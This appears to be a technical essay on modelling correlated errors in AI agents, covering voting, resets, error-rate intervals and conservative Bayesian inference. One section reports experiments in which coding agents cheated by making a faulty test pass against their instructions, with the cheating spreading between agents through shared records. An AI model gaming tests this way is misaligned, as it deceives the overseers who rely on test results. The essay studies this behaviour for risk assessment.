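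*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each is a Bayesian network, in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which. The probability that an attacker completes a step depends on success at the previous step and on the AI's benchmark score. The score is somewhat like a regime because a more capable AI can help with every step, but unlike a regime, the score stays fixed throughout the attack.

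A model that conditions on only the previous step can miss some of the dependence that a hidden regime creates. For the two-regime agent, it would estimate the chance of three errors in a row at one in 49,000, when the true figure is one in 43,000. Murray and colleagues' assumption that alternative techniques succeed or fail independently could matter more. When two techniques each work half the time, at least one works 75% of the time if they are independent, but only 50% of the time if they always succeed or fail together.

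Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found that most current models assume independent parameters, which they consider rarely justified. They explain that modellers do this because ten parameters have 45 pairs, each of which could have its own correlation. A model with two shared regimes needs only 21 numbers for ten steps (one regime probability and two success rates per step), compared with 55 for ten probabilities and all their correlations. This reduction holds only if the regime is the main reason the steps depend on each other.

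*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) offers two other methods. One is a copula, a function that links separate distributions without representing the cause of the link. The other is a Markov chain over the states of successive events, which is closer to a regime model.

### Why more copies help less than expected

Suppose several copies of the two-regime agent answer a yes-or-no question and the majority decides. If the copies share a regime, the error from ignoring this in a risk estimate grows with the number of copies.

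| Copies voting | Wrong majority, if independent | Wrong majority, if they share a regime | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0116 | 0.0116 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.00040 | 0.00146 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.000000025 | 0.0000066 | 260 |

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model of this form, with nine voters and a shared-failure state that sets all their error rates.

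Voting still greatly helps the two-regime agent, because each copy is right 95% of the time even in the degraded regime. It stops helping if a shared condition makes each copy wrong more than half the time. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) shows that the probability of such conditions sets a floor on the error rate that adding copies cannot lower. For example, if a misleading document makes each copy wrong 60% of the time on 1% of questions, a majority vote among very many copies will get nearly all of those questions wrong.

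Real models often fail together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best single model scored 90.5%, though comparing it with the vote is a little unfair because the other 14 voters were weaker. The shared errors came from particular questions, so they are evidence that the models found the same questions difficult, not that they were in a regime that lasts over many steps.

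Using a different model as the reviewer may reduce the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer. Errors were also more strongly correlated between accurate models, so two very good reviewers may be less independent than two mediocre ones.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also become dependent by seeing each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this, with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated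 if it made the faulty test pass.

Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, which cheated 7% of the time working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

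These rates can go straight into an event tree. Suppose one agent works with an empty record and a second agent then sees its submission. The first cheats with probability 0.33, and if it does, the second cheats with probability 0.94, so both cheat with probability 0.33 × 0.94 = 0.31. The second agent's overall rate is 0.34, so assuming independence would give only 0.33 × 0.34 = 0.11. A shared regime would be the wrong model here, because the first agent's action changes the second agent's behaviour.

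Rejecting a cheat only partly stopped it from spreading to other agents. An AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) also cheated. An early warning from an honest agent worked better. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, but 82% did when the record showed it as accepted.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one agent in each network to cheat in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, no agents besides the planted ones cheated in 3,055 submissions.

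Cheating rates depend heavily on the task, and also on the model and the setup. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. When the record contained no accepted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna's rate was 4% in one experiment and 44% in another. An analyst would have to measure the rates again for each system. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the study is weaker evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

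### Resetting after an error

After an error, the two-regime agent is probably in the degraded regime. The chance that its next 100 steps are free of errors is 0.29 if the run continues, and 0.51 if a reset restores the normal regime. Even if the agent had to repeat 79 steps after the reset, it would be at least as likely to finish without another error as if it had continued.

But this assumes that the regime is a property of the run rather than the task. The agent with fixed task difficulty and the same first-error times also has a 0.29 chance of 100 error-free steps after an error, and restarting it on the same task doesn't change that chance.

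*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) proposes a model in which a failed attempt stays in the agent's context and makes later attempts worse. One coding agent solved 76.1% of tasks at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If the attempts were independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Yang's model matches the 81.2% almost exactly because Yang chose its one free parameter to match that number. Differences in task difficulty would explain the data equally well. An agent with a 0.94 chance of success per attempt on 81% of tasks, and no chance on the rest, would get nearly the same results.

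Yang also reports that an agent that started afresh each time solved 33.2% of tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five. If the attempts had been independent, it would have solved about 86.7% within five. Yang attributes this gap to task difficulty. Because even fresh starts solved far fewer tasks than independence would imply, Yang's estimate that clearing the context would let the first agent solve 21% more tasks is probably much too high.

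There is better evidence that some problems come from the run rather than the task. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to proceed after a failed check on the same 82 engineering tasks. Agents that just continued were the first to stop improving. Restarting from the beginning raised the final success rate for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and returning to an earlier point chosen by the agent raised it further. Task difficulty can't explain these gains, because the tasks were the same. But both methods restored the context and the files and gave the agent notes from its earlier attempts, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes helped.

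Vaid separated the effect of the context from that of the task more cleanly. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat on one problem were given a new problem with an empty record. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents who had never seen the cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. The increase therefore came mostly from the conversation, and a reset removed most of it.

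A reset can also discard what an agent has learned from earlier errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 56.8% of later errors overall. They may have learned from the first recovery, although some types of error may just be easier to fix.

### The interval around the error rate

A risk estimate also needs an interval around the error rate, and bursts of errors make that interval wider. If the two-regime agent made 116 errors in 10,000 steps, the 95% interval would be 0.0085 to 0.0147, instead of the 0.0095 to 0.0137 that independent steps would give. If the highest acceptable rate were 0.014, the agent would pass on the narrower interval but not on the wider one.

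Testing many copies at once doesn't solve this if they share a regime. For N outcomes with pairwise correlation ρ, *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average as

p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The correlation ρ between copies of the two-regime agent at the same step is 0.032. A hundred copies therefore provide as much information as 24 independent ones, and adding more copies can't raise that number above 31. Spreading the tests over time is more informative because the regime can change between them.

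### Regimes that testing never entered

Suppose a component has an error rate of 0.00001 per step in its normal regime and never leaves that regime during 10,000 test steps. If its chance of entering a bad regime is e per step, the chance of seeing no entry is (1 − e)^10,000. This falls to 5% when e is about 0.0003, which is the 95% upper bound on e.

If the bad regime lasts 25 steps on average and has an error rate of 0.05 per step, each entry causes an average of 1.25 errors. At the upper bound on the entry rate, the bad regime would add nearly 0.0004 errors per step, more than 35 times the normal rate. Lowering the bound on these added errors to 0.00001 per step would take about 375,000 test steps without an entry.

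The calculation assumes that the analyst would notice an entry into the regime. If only errors are visible, about 43% of spells in the regime produce no errors and so go unnoticed. After 10,000 steps without an error, the upper bound on the probability of entry per step is then 0.00053, and the regime could add 0.00066 errors per step. An analyst who assumed independent steps would conclude from the same record that the error rate was below 0.0003.

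These bounds also apply only to the conditions tested. If a regime begins only after 1,000 steps of accumulated context, 100-step tests will miss it no matter how many are run.

### What old evidence is worth in new conditions

Some engineers handle untested conditions with *conservative Bayesian inference*. The analyst states a few beliefs, considers every prior distribution that fits them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of those priors gives when updated on the data.

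*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven safely in winter and will now drive in summer. The analyst is 80% confident that the failure probability per driving scenario is at most 0.0001 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The analyst wants to show that the summer failure probability is at most 0.001. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the paper reports 84.4% confidence in this claim. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure raises the confidence to 89.9%, which the paper equates to the effect of about 120 more summer scenarios.

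These figures appear to be too high, because the following prior fits all the stated beliefs and gives lower ones.

| Prior probability | Failure probability in winter | Failure probability in summer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | Just above 0.001 | Just above 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0 | Just above 0.001 |

With this prior, the confidence is 0.83 without the winter evidence and 0.85 with it. After 10,000 clean winter scenarios, the confidence would drop to 0.76, because such a long record favours the last row, in which the car never fails in winter but is unsafe in summer. That row corresponds to a regime that testing never entered, and winter driving can't rule it out.

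The conservative response is to make a smaller claim. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) notes that test flights before certification might number only 1,000, while aircraft of the Airbus A320 series had already made over 62 million flights. Testing can't support a claim about that many flights, but it may support one about a small fleet's first six months. If those months go well, they become evidence for a claim about the next six months with a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a similar method, confidence bootstrapping, for self-driving cars.

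The same reasoning works for an unseen regime. Let q be the analyst's prior probability that the regime doesn't exist, and e its chance of entry per step if it does. After n steps without an entry,

P(no entry in the next m steps) = [q + (1 − q)(1 − e)^(n + m)] / [q + (1 − q)(1 − e)^n].

The analyst doesn't know e, so the conservative answer uses whichever value makes this probability lowest. With q at 0.9 and 10,000 steps without an entry, the results are:

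| Next steps | Lowest probability of no entry |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.996 |
| 10,000 | 0.974 |
| 100,000 | 0.927 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.905 |

The test adds a lot to the prior confidence of 0.9 for a short period, but almost nothing for a million steps. The result depends on the ratio of m to n, so after 20,000 steps without an entry, the analyst could allow 2,000 more steps at the same 0.996.

This approach needs a good reason for the 90%, such as an argument from the system's design, and such a reason is hard to find for a language model. It also needs the next period to resemble the last, with similar tasks and the same model.
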